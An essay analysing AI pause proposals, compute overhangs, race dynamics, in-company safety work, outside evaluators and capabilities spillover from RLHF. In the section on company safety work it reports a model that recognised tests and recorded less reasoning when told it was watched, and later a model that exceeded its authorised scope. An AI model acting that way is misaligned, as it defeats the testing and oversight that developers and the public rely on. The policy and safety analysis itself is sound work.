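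Jeffrey Heninger looked for overhangs in the history of other technologies and found no good example. He searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for steady growth, a stop with an outside cause, and then unusually fast growth back to the old trend. The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 with the Second World War and didn't properly resume until 1963, when drivers began to use jet engines. Speeds then rose very fast for two years, without quite returning to the earlier trend. Progress in fibre-optic cables paused and then fully recovered, but the cause of the pause was a technical obstacle in the cables themselves.

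Heninger suggested that overhangs are rare partly because governments seldom lift a ban all at once. For example, American scientists stopped experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, and strict guidelines replaced the ban the following year. He also thought that a ban ends the excitement that attracts investors and talented people, and that skilled workers are slow to return.

His review makes a large jump less likely, but it is weaker evidence than "several hundred graphs" suggests, because only a pause with an outside cause tests the idea and few technologies have had one. The land speed record also had the feature that matters in the rejoinder about chips, since jet engines kept improving for air forces and airlines regardless of what racing drivers did. AI falls between this case and a technology that is the only customer for its main input. AI developers buy a large share of the most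 advanced chips, so a pause would hurt chip makers more than a halt in car racing hurt engine makers.

### Which kinds of pause leave a large overhang

*Cruxes for overhang* (2023), by the research group AI Impacts, breaks the dispute into separate questions. It starts from the claim that limits on training compute cause a later burst of progress only if someone suddenly reverses or evades the policy and developers can then catch up with where they would have been. If governments keep the limits in place and nobody can get around them, there is no burst, however much developers could do without the limits.

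A policy can end suddenly in several ways. The government may let it expire, or developers may meet a condition for ending it. A court may strike it down. Legislators may also repeal it in a panic when a foreign rival gets ahead, like the panic among Americans after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Evasion of the policy depends partly on where the limit lies, because monitoring only the very largest training runs is much easier than monitoring moderately large ones as well.

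AI Impacts thinks catching up after a pause would fall somewhere between two simple models. In the first, a developer that stops for a year returns to the old trend as soon as it resumes. In the second, it picks up where it left off and stays a year behind. One reason to doubt the first model is that a company will do better at an enormous training run if it has done one a tenth of the size the year before. Another is that better models speed up further progress by bringing in revenue, attracting staff, producing useful data and helping with research, and a pause weakens all of these effects.

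A comment on *Cruxes for overhang* suggests that developers short of computing power might work harder on efficiency and find methods they would otherwise have missed. If some of those methods also worked at large scale, capabilities could end up above the old trend once computing power was available again. AI Impacts doubts that researchers can switch so easily from scaling up to inventing better algorithms, and asks why a company that could make more algorithmic progress wasn't already doing so. That objection seems right for companies already racing as hard as they can, though a long shortage might still change what they work on.

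The final question in the list is how bad it would be if progress were delayed but then rapid. AI Impacts thinks time is worth more late in AI development, when researchers have stronger models to work with and a clearer idea of what the dangerous ones will look like.

A limit on the size of training runs that expires on a fixed date leaves a large overhang, because research, chip production and investment all continue and companies can plan for the day it ends. A pause that also halts capability research leaves a smaller overhang, mostly in hardware. If governments also stopped the production of advanced chips, the overhang would be little more than what developers had already built. AI Impacts prefers a limit that rises gradually, or safety audits for each large training run, to a fixed limit that ends all at once. A gradual rise lets developers use up the overhang in steps, so even a large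 one need not cause a sudden jump in capabilities.

### Other ways for a pause to backfire

Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote his essay in a personal capacity. He supports serious efforts to make it possible to slow AI down, but thinks they could do more harm than good. One risk he lists is overhang, because a society that hasn't adapted to the stored-up progress might suffer when it arrives. His greatest concern is concentration of power. An international restriction might put all frontier development into one project, or rely on one country with overwhelming military power to enforce it, and whoever controlled that project or country could abuse their power. He also worries that democracies might unwisely give up ground to authoritarian states, and that clumsy restrictions would cause a political backlash without making anyone safer.

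A long pause would also leave humanity exposed for longer to other dangers, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, which safe superintelligence might reduce. Carlsmith puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1% a year. Even if safe superintelligence removed that risk completely, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points. If the deaths of people alive today are counted the same way, the reduction would have to be nearly one percentage point. He thinks a pause could easily meet either standard for some years, though perhaps not for decades. These other dangers therefore give little reason to oppose a short pause, but they do limit how long a pause should last.

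Carlsmith is less confident about algorithms. Governments can find data centres and track advanced chips, but a secret research group needs far less equipment, and the surveillance needed to rule one out would be frightening in itself. He calculates how long a group that ignored the pause would need to catch up. A group with 10% of the leader's computing power would catch up once algorithms had become ten times as efficient. If the computing power needed halves every 8 months, that takes 3.3 halvings, or 27 months. A group with 1% needs 6.6 halvings, or about four and a half years.

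The answer depends heavily on the rate of progress. The table's halving times of 14 and 5 months are the ends of Ho and colleagues' interval. A rate of 6 times a year is slightly faster than the 5-month end, and AI progress might reach it if AI systems did more of the research.

| Algorithmic progress | Catch-up time with 10% of the compute | Catch-up time with 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed halves every 14 months | 47 months | 93 months |
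| Halves every 8 months | 27 months | 53 months |
| Efficiency grows 3.5 times a year | 22 months | 44 months |
| Compute needed halves every 5 months | 17 months | 33 months |
| Efficiency grows 6 times a year | 15 months | 31 months |

These times are probably too short for a small secret group during a real pause, because they are based on the group benefiting from progress as fast as the whole field makes today, and much of that progress comes from experiments that use large amounts of computing power. Carlsmith expects algorithmic progress to slow if a pause greatly reduces both capabilities work and the computing power for experiments. Catching up with the leader is also not a disaster in itself, because the group has then only reached a level where the leader judged it best to stop, but it would be dangerous for the group to keep going.

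Governments could respond by lowering the limit on computing power as algorithms improve. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could use such controls to prevent anyone from building potentially world-ending AI for at least a few years. But an international pause has to let development resume at some point, and judging whether a new system is safe may require inspectors to see its developer's secrets. If they pass those secrets to a rival government's hidden project, that project will need less time to catch up.

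The catch-up calculation also matters for the overhang. A leader who learns that a secret project has nearly caught up has a strong reason to abandon the pause immediately and use all its chips. Ending a pause that suddenly produces a jump in capabilities. A pause should therefore be shorter than the likely catch-up time, or its organisers should have a plan for ending it gradually even under pressure.

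### Compute caps and the dispute in late 2026

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, November 2026) proposes a way to slow AI companies without stopping them. Companies would disclose how they use their computing power and could devote only a limited share of it to making AI more capable. Larsen and Dean, who write for the AI Futures Project, roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by about a year. They think a year's delay is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more lasting.

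The cap would leave some overhang. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, a company cuts the share of its computing power used for capability research from 64% to 15% and moves most of the freed computing power to serving customers. The company would keep the chips and could switch them back when the cap ended. Returning to 64% would more than quadruple its computing power for capability research, before counting any chips bought in the meantime.

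The backlog of ideas would be much smaller, because the cap covers experiments as well as training. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* models software progress as research effort divided by a difficulty that rises as software improves. In a model like this, a company that does less research for a year falls behind. Its progress speeds up when the cap ends, but it starts from a lower level and doesn't recover the progress it missed. The same analysis suggests that a tenfold cut in computing power would probably slow progress somewhat more than the model indicates, since some new capabilities may require training an AI system from scratch.

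A cap can also rise in steps, for instance from 15% to 25% and then to 40%, so that the chips return gradually. The main danger is that the year ends without a lasting agreement and every company drops the cap on the same day.

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* also prefers a hard cap on the computing power for internal research, and lists six-month pauses on training runs among the measures with significant downsides. It argues for moving slowly through a critical window, the range of capabilities in which work to reduce risk achieves the most. A pause that comes too early delays progress before the window, and an overhang could then let developers move through the window quickly.

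Another option, from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, is to make companies wait perhaps nine months after training a model before using it for AI research. Newer models would keep becoming available for research, but always with that lag. If the rule ended overnight, companies would gain up to nine months of progress in research tools at once, so this rule too would need to end gradually.

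The argument over Amodei's second essay shows how much the type of restriction matters. Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model for six weeks. Lifland estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continued and would make up about 94% of the lost time. Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day waiting period after training each new model. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reported that the company may not use the new model for research on the next one's capabilities during that period. Lifland estimated that keeping this rule throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. By these estimates, the waiting period would cause several times as much delay as the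 six-week postponement of training. The figures come from one group's model, but it is plausible that the waiting period has a larger effect because it slows research that would otherwise continue during a training delay.

Amodei's reasons against a pause don't include overhang. Lifland's proposed pause would also halt research and development, so it would leave a much smaller overhang than the pauses Belrose criticised. Someone who rejected the overhang objection could still agree with either Amodei or Lifland.

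They also disagree about how to slow down. Amodei wants regulators to be able to block the training or release of a model that passes certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards. Lifland finds caps on research compute more promising. If a company continued its research while waiting for approval, Amodei's approach could build up an overhang. But the company would face another check at the next threshold, so it couldn't use all the accumulated research at once. Carlsmith favours repeated checks at each new level of capability over a single pause, because he doesn't expect researchers to solve alignment once and for all during one long break.

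### When the objection reverses the sign

To see when a pause helps, we can count the safety work that people can do before dangerous AI arrives. A month of work with today's models counts as 1, and a month with the stronger models that come later counts as w.

Suppose that dangerous AI would arrive in 48 months without a pause. If governments pause development for 36 months and developers return to the old trend within six months of restarting, dangerous AI still arrives in month 48. The pause gains no time and replaces 36 months of work on stronger models with 36 months of work on today's, which does harm if w is above 1.

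If dangerous AI would otherwise have arrived in 24 months, the same pause followed by a six-month rush postpones it to month 42. Researchers gain 36 months with today's models and lose 18 of the 24 months they would have had with stronger ones, so the pause does harm only if w is above 2. If the backlog takes 18 months to use instead of six, they lose only six months with stronger models, and the pause does harm only if w is above 6.

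The pause with slower research and spending, which left an overhang of about 30, also gives a better result in the 48-month case. Even if developers used that overhang instantly, dangerous AI would arrive in month 66. Researchers would gain 36 months with today's models and lose 18 with stronger ones, so the break-even value of w would again be 2.

Nobody has measured w. Someone who agrees with Belrose that researchers learn little without better models will put it high, while Amodei's view that current models are very informative suggests a lower value. w also depends on how people use the time. Negotiating a treaty or passing a law doesn't require a stronger model, so for that work w could be close to 1, or below 1 if the early months are the best time to reach a deal.

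The objection is strong enough to make a pause harmful on balance when four conditions all hold: the pause covers only the largest training runs, so research, chip production and investment continue; it ends suddenly; dangerous AI would not have arrived until well after that end date without the pause; and safety work with stronger models is worth considerably more than work with today's. A proposal to freeze training at today's level for a fixed term, made by someone who expects dangerous AI in ten years, could easily meet all four.

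When only some of these conditions hold, the objection usually makes the pause less useful but not harmful, because developers catch up only partly or slowly and some of the delay remains. The terms of the pause can still matter a great deal. If a gradual end would give a benefit of 3 and a sudden end would cause a harm of 6, the pause is worth having only if the chance of a sudden end is below one third. A campaigner who got a rising ceiling into the bill could therefore turn a harmful pause into a good one.

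The objection fails if the pause holds back the other inputs along with training, or if governments lift it slowly enough that developers never have a large backlog to use at once. It also fails against a permanent pause, but critics can then object to losing AI's benefits forever and to the power needed to enforce it.

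## Judging safety work inside AI companies: does it speed up the race?

AI companies do a great deal of safety work on their own. Their staff test models for dangerous abilities, train them to behave, and look for signs that they deceive people. Some critics think this work contributes to race acceleration, which means that competing developers try to get ahead faster or more recklessly. A safety team that causes enough race acceleration does net harm even if its research is excellent.

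The right baseline depends on the decision being judged. When Amodei says that Anthropic lowers the total risk from AI, he is comparing the world with one in which Anthropic does not exist. Someone deciding whether to join its safety team, or to fund an outside group that works with the team, should compare two worlds that both contain Anthropic. A person could therefore think that founding the company was a mistake and that working on safety there is now a good idea.

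### How safety work could speed up a race

Safety work can make a product fit to sell. Few businesses will pay for a model that insults their customers, so training it not to is partly product development. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, point out that AI that seems safe attracts funding, which brings dangerous AI sooner. A particular project is harmful in this way only if it noticeably raises the company's income, the company spends much of that money on capabilities, and the company would not have done the work anyway. The last condition often fails, because companies have commercial reasons to pay for politeness and reliability themselves. A charity that pays for them is mostly subsidising the company. A product launch that waited for a safeguard, or salespeople using it to win customers, would be good evidence that the safeguard raises income. Testing whether a model secretly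 works against its developers has a weaker link to sales.

A good reputation for safety also attracts staff. Amodei says that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice. He asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He presents this as a benefit, but critics can point out that a company that attracts talented people can also build capable models faster. Hiring them adds little to the speed of the whole field if they would otherwise have joined a rival, and more if they would have stayed at a university. A survey of recruits' other job offers would help show which is more common.

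Safety work can also make a company look more legitimate to politicians. If lawmakers drop a bill because a company has invited in outside evaluators, the evaluators have done harm unless they are as good a check as the law would have been. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges also thinks METR is too small and that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator. But to show that its work does harm, a critic would need to find an official or legislator who demanded less of AI companies because METR was there. Amodei has asked governments to make such evaluators compulsory, which is evidence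 against this kind of harm.

Managers may also become complacent if they believe a reassuring result and take risks they would otherwise have avoided. Evidence of this would be a manager who brought forward a release date or cancelled another precaution after a model passed its tests. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra, as Rodriguez (2026) describes it in a podcast episode for 80,000 Hours, was instead a failure to act on a warning. She says that Astra recognised about half the time that it was in a test, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. By her account, the testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. The public may still have been falsely reassured, because OpenAI called Astra the world's "most intelligent and aligned model".

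Finally, safety work may slow careful companies but not careless ones. Showing this would require knowing how much delay each precaution causes, which companies adopt it, and whether the delay changes who reaches dangerous capabilities first.

### What "worsening race dynamics" means

People often call a company's decision "bad for race dynamics" without saying what they expect its rivals to do. Anthropic's release of Claude 3 in March 2024 led to a dispute over race dynamics among people worried about AI risk. Claude 3 competed directly with OpenAI's best models, and critics feared that OpenAI would speed up in response.

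One fear was that OpenAI would spend less time testing its next model before release, and another was that it would move people and computing power from alignment to capabilities. If OpenAI brought its next release forward by three months, it would more likely cut time from safety testing or product development than from the training that makes a model capable, because it needed a model better than Claude 3. Less testing of a model too weak to cause a catastrophe would do little direct harm, but it might set a precedent for later, more dangerous models. However, an embarrassing failure caused by hasty testing might lead the company to test the next model more carefully.

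Moving existing alignment researchers to capabilities would have been inefficient, because they had different skills and motives, and people outside the company would probably have heard about it. A more plausible worry concerned resources that OpenAI had not yet allocated. A company that has just lost a long lead might not give alignment the new chips and hires that it might have given it otherwise. Outsiders would see only that the alignment team had not grown.

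Defenders of the release replied that Claude 3 was not far enough ahead to change OpenAI's plans much, and that Anthropic's position among the leaders had pushed others to adopt written safety policies. Critics answered that if the policies were inadequate, copying them could give the whole industry a false sense of security.

Release dates alone could not have settled the argument. A company could release a model earlier without being more reckless if it did the same amount of testing, or it could keep its release date and cut testing. It would be more useful to compare the days of testing per model and the share of computing power devoted to safety before and after a rival's release, but companies seldom publish either figure.

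### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple mathematical model of why competition could make AI developers less safe. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

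Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Each team picks the safety level that is best for it given the others' choices, so the outcome is a Nash equilibrium.

In an example with five teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and all start at complete safety (s = 1). If one team lowers s by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/µ, or 0.005. Winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0, so the team gains 0.005. It also loses 0.002, because it adds a 0.01 chance of disaster in the one case in five in which it would have won anyway. The gain is larger than the loss, so every team has reason to cut safety. As safety falls, winning becomes less valuable, because the winner is more likely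 to cause a disaster. At s = 0.4, the gain from another cut is 0.005 × 0.4 = 0.002, which equals the loss, so the teams stop there, with a 60% chance of disaster.

With two teams the cost of the first cut would be 0.01 × ½, or 0.005. That already equals the gain, so both teams stay at complete safety. In general, s = µ/(en) when no team knows any capabilities, up to a maximum of 1. The paper has formulas for two other cases, in which each team knows its own capability or everyone knows everyone's. With µ = 2 they give these chances of disaster:

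| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More knowledge makes things worse here because a team can see when risks are worth taking. A team that knows it is weak has to cut safety to have any hope of winning. When everyone's capability is public, a leader with a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead. At e = 1, the leader's safety equals its lead, so a lead of 0.3 means a 70% chance of disaster.

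Adding teams usually raises the danger as well, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%.

Founding a new frontier company would usually be harmful in this model, but safety research can reduce the risk. If research halves the amount that precautions subtract from a team's score, the score becomes c − s/2, which is mathematically the same as doubling µ. For five teams at e = 1, the chance of disaster then falls from 60% to 20% if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and from 67% to 45% if every team knows all of them. This assumes that every team gets the improved methods, which is a good argument for publishing them.

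The result about knowledge concerns knowledge of capabilities, so it applies to outside evaluators when their reports show rivals how close they are to each other. Evaluators can also confirm that a company has taken the precautions it promised. The model doesn't cover this role, because nobody in it can make or check a promise. Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements as a way out of the equilibrium, and note that secrecy makes them harder to reach.

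The model leaves out a great deal, including regulators, investors, customers and lawsuits. Its teams choose once, they all have the same enmity, and only one can win. In the model, every precaution slows a team down, so it cannot represent safety work that helps sell a product. Nobody has measured µ or e for the AI industry, so the percentages show the direction of each effect and are not forecasts.

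### Whether safety research puts the most reckless company in front

The worry about slowing careful companies has been developed into an argument against strong safety research combined with weak regulation. It has four premises:

1. Companies with more capable AI improve it faster.
2. Careful companies improve their AI more slowly than reckless ones.
3. Reckless companies are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
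4. Without strong advocacy and regulation, careful companies will adopt more of the precautions that safety research recommends.

If all four hold, careful companies fall further behind with each new safeguard, and a reckless company is likely to take the lead.

A simple example with invented figures can test the argument. Suppose two companies are equally likely to build dangerous AI first. The careful one causes a catastrophe 20% of the time if it wins, and the reckless one 40%, so the total risk is 30%. Safety research then cuts the careful company's figure to 15% and doesn't change the reckless company's. If the odds of winning stay the same, total risk falls to 27.5%. If the new precautions slow the careful company down, the benefit shrinks, and it disappears when that company's chance of winning falls to 40%, since 0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 40 = 30.

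The length of delay needed to do that depends on how close the race is. If the gap between the two companies' arrival dates follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of six months, a delay of about a month and a half is enough. So the argument isn't far-fetched, but it depends heavily on the fourth premise. If the reckless company adopts just enough of the research to bring its own figure down from 40% to 36%, the careful company can be delayed by nearly three and a half months before the research does harm.

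The second premise is the most doubtful. Precautions use computing power and staff time, and careful companies sometimes turn down profitable contracts. Supporters of the argument cite the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, which kept federal contractors from using its products. But if Amodei is right, a reputation for safety also attracts staff and customers. Critics can consistently say that safety work makes a company richer and faster and that it makes the company fall behind only if they mean different kinds of work. For example, work that customers value may speed a company up, while long tests before a release may slow it down.

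Research can lead to regulation, though the fourth premise treats the two as separate. The Decoder reports that Amodei called earlier in 2026 for mandatory tests by outside experts and for a government agency with the power to block dangerous models. He cited Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview, which disrupted cybersecurity around the world, though his call may not lead to a law. Most people who make the four-premise argument conclude that funders should spend more on policy, preferably without cutting research, and this advice is sound even if safety research does no harm.

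### Whether safety only makes the fall higher

Cappelen and colleagues have a more general argument. A climber is certain to fall. When she is four feet off the ground she asks for chalk, which will help her to climb higher but won't prevent the fall. Giving it to her turns broken bones into a death. They argue that AI safety measures may be like the chalk, and use four premises:

1. An AI failure is certain to happen. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
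2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the first failure, because they postpone it.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

The argument doesn't apply to every safety measure. Sterilising surgical instruments, for instance, doesn't make them more powerful over time. The paper presents the conclusion as a puzzle, in which anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

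Most people would reject the first. Nobody knows that the climber will fall. If a fall now does 10 units of harm and a fall from higher up does 30, the chalk is worth giving once it makes her more than two thirds likely to reach the top, even if reaching the top has no value in itself. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety would have to become almost perfect as AI grows more powerful. Safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, and causing damage takes much less precision than preventing it. Even if AI's protective and destructive abilities stayed evenly matched on average, a temporary imbalance could be disastrous. These are reasons to expect a failure eventually, but they don't make it certain. In answering another objection, Cappelen and colleagues accept that complete confidence in an AI Armageddon is unwarranted, because a superintelligent AI might simply ignore us.

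Rejecting certainty does not dispose of the argument completely, though. Suppose that the damage from a failure is 1 in the first year and doubles every year. Without safety measures the chance of a failure is 50% a year, and with them it is 10%. The expected damage then depends on how long the danger lasts and on whether the first failure puts an end to AI development:

| | Without safety measures | With them |
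|---|---|---|
| Danger lasts 4 years, first failure ends development | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Danger lasts 10 years, first failure ends development | 5.0 | 44.5 |
| Danger lasts 4 years, development continues after failures | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| Danger lasts 10 years, development continues after failures | 511.5 | 102.3 |

The measures do harm only in the second row. There the chance of any failure within ten years is about 65% with the measures, so failure isn't certain, but an early and fairly mild failure would have prevented a much worse one. The argument holds only if the dangerous period is long and an early failure would stop people from building more powerful AI.

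The Hugging Face attack led to temporary pauses, but the companies went on building more capable models. This counts against the second belief, but the evidence is weak because the attack was far too mild to be a failure in the paper's sense. A disaster with 10,000 deaths might provoke a much stronger response. Even so, it would be strange to regret preventing such a disaster without being fairly sure of that response.

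The paper also considers mitigation, or measures that limit the damage from a failure, like handles that a falling climber can grab. It expresses doubt that mitigation could keep up with very powerful AI, but concedes that handles could be a great idea even if they let the climber go higher. This gives funders a reason to favour measures that still help after something has gone wrong, such as a reliable way to shut down a large group of agents.

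### The case for the work, and the record of 2026

People who defend safety work inside AI companies say that the companies would race anyway, and the companies' written policies support this. Rodriguez reports that in 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework saying it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. In February 2026, Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its promise to pause. If competition is strong enough to make both companies weaken their promises, one more safety researcher is unlikely to intensify it much. But these changes also show that companies can withdraw what safety staff have won because of what a rival does.

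Mowshowitz disputes the idea that Anthropic is merely responding to a race. He argues that by competing to build superintelligence, Anthropic induces others to do the same, and that it could set an example from second place. Amodei agrees that a company can set an example without leading, though he thinks the effect is weaker. Mowshowitz's objection is to how fast Anthropic develops its models, and it is much weaker against the people who test them.

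Safety staff may also stop or delay something dangerous. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for some weeks in the summer to tighten security and run more tests on Astra. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August, Anthropic wrote that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. In late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

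The shelved release is the best evidence that testing matters, because OpenAI gave up a product launch over a problem its own tests had found. But withholding a model from the public doesn't necessarily slow development. Criminals can't use a shelved model they have no access to, but its developer could still use it to build the next one. Elon Musk said in September that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from public use, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

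The pauses lasted weeks, and both companies resumed. Stopping alone is also becoming a bigger disadvantage. OpenAI says its agents do about three days of work for every day that its human researchers do, and Rodriguez points out that once AI does all the research, a company that stops for a month could fall several months behind. That would strengthen the four-premise argument over time, and it gives safety staff a reason to seek rules that bind every company.

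According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in July on being able to pace AI development, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. People who had refused on principle to work for these companies could not have signed it.

#### Whether OpenAI matched Anthropic's commitment

Another defence is that one company's commitment may lead others to match it. Amodei's September essay tested this. He proposed that companies first give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, that companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that governments finally seek agreements with authoritarian states. He committed Anthropic to the first step immediately. He said the evaluators should check whether a company keeps its safety promises, and compared them to the supervisors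 regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly agreed and said OpenAI would take the first step too.

Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would leak trade secrets. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

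Ten days later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had started work. Six METR employees have offices, company computers and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings, and METR may publicly question a redaction.

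OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four outside organisations. One is Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert human control and whether anyone would notice. They may explain publicly how OpenAI limited their work.

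These terms fall well short of employee-like access. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal messages, and if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's staff, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. METR's assignment at OpenAI covers one large training run. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the projects but notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was the main purpose of Amodei's proposal.

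OpenAI had also fired three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, ostensibly for sharing information improperly with outside collaborators. All three say the company is retreating from Altman's promise. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they show that safety staff who want to influence a company from inside depend on it to keep employing them.

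Altman's pledge came so soon after Amodei's essay that the essay very probably prompted it. The cause of the programme itself is less clear. OpenAI linked it to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that included outside assessments. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California was also suing the company over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control in 80 incidents. Anthropic's example may have been the main cause, or political pressure might have produced the same four contracts without it.

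### Judging without a comparison

The effect of safety teams at OpenAI and Anthropic is hard to judge because nobody has observed either company without one. If a company pauses its work, safety staff may have prevented something dangerous, but lawyers or frightened executives might have ordered the same pause without them. If no catastrophe happens, the models may have been too weak to cause one, whatever anybody did. And a company that relaxes its policy might have relaxed it earlier and further if nobody inside had objected.

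Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI doesn't solve the problem, because both have safety teams, recruit from the same pool of people, and react to each other's announcements. The difference between them would understate Anthropic's influence if its example made OpenAI more careful, but could make Anthropic look better than it deserves if competition from Anthropic made OpenAI hurry.

Before testing a model, a company could record its planned release date, the result that would change the plan, and who can change it. After a few releases, an outside evaluator with access to those records could count how often bad results delayed a release and how often good results brought one forward. Frequent delays after bad results would support the claim that safety staff can stop releases. If good results often brought releases forward and bad results changed nothing, the tests would be helping the company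 race, and its testers would have good reason to work elsewhere.

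## Judging technical safety research: how far does it advance capabilities?

Safety research can also do harm through its results, wherever the researchers work. Research meant to make AI systems safer can also make them more capable, which is called capabilities spillover. If a university group publishes a way to make models more obedient, every AI company can use it to build a better product, including companies that ignore the group's warnings. The research does net harm if the spillover reduces safety by more than the result improves it.

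### How a safety result becomes a capability gain

A method that makes models follow instructions also makes them useful. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) point out in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that people prefer smarter models. Training a model on people's preferences about its summaries or code therefore partly trains it to be smarter. They make a similar point about truthfulness, because one way to make a model more truthful is to make it more accurate, which is a gain in capability.

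An explanation of how a model works may suggest a better design. For example, if researchers discover why a model loses track of long documents, they might use the discovery to check whether the model is reasoning honestly, and an engineer might use it to build a model with a better memory. *I Would Have Solved Alignment*, an essay against excessive caution, quotes several people who have warned that interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, could have this kind of spillover. They include Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early AI safety organisation. The quoted warnings don't include measurements of spillover that has occurred.

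A safety test can also become a training target. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was meant to help researchers study how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. But a developer who trains a model to answer such questions better also makes it better at science, even if nobody has learned how to supervise it.

All of these are direct gains, because the model itself can do more. Spillover can also work through investment, when a safety method helps sell a model and the income pays for a larger one. Researchers can look for direct gains in their own experiments before they publish, but those experiments can't measure the effect on future investment, which may be larger.

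### The dispute over RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known case. A language model that has only been pretrained just continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. In RLHF, people compare the model's answers and choose the better ones. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the first model until the reward model scores its answers highly. RLHF is useful for goals that people can recognise but can't easily write down as rules, such as being helpful without being rude. A simpler alternative, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate examples of good answers.

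Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, and OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT. About two months after ChatGPT's release, he defended his work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano 2023). He wrote that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training AI with expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had little interest in how it might go wrong. He wanted a working basic version so that people could study harder problems, such as models that mislead the people who judge them. More ambitious proposals also build on RLHF, including debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge.

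Christiano thought the spillover was small. Imitating good answers worked nearly as well as RLHF, so RLHF made little difference to companies' income at the time, and he expected companies to adopt it anyway once it mattered. His wild guess was that he was among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not the top ten. He also guessed that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. These last two guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

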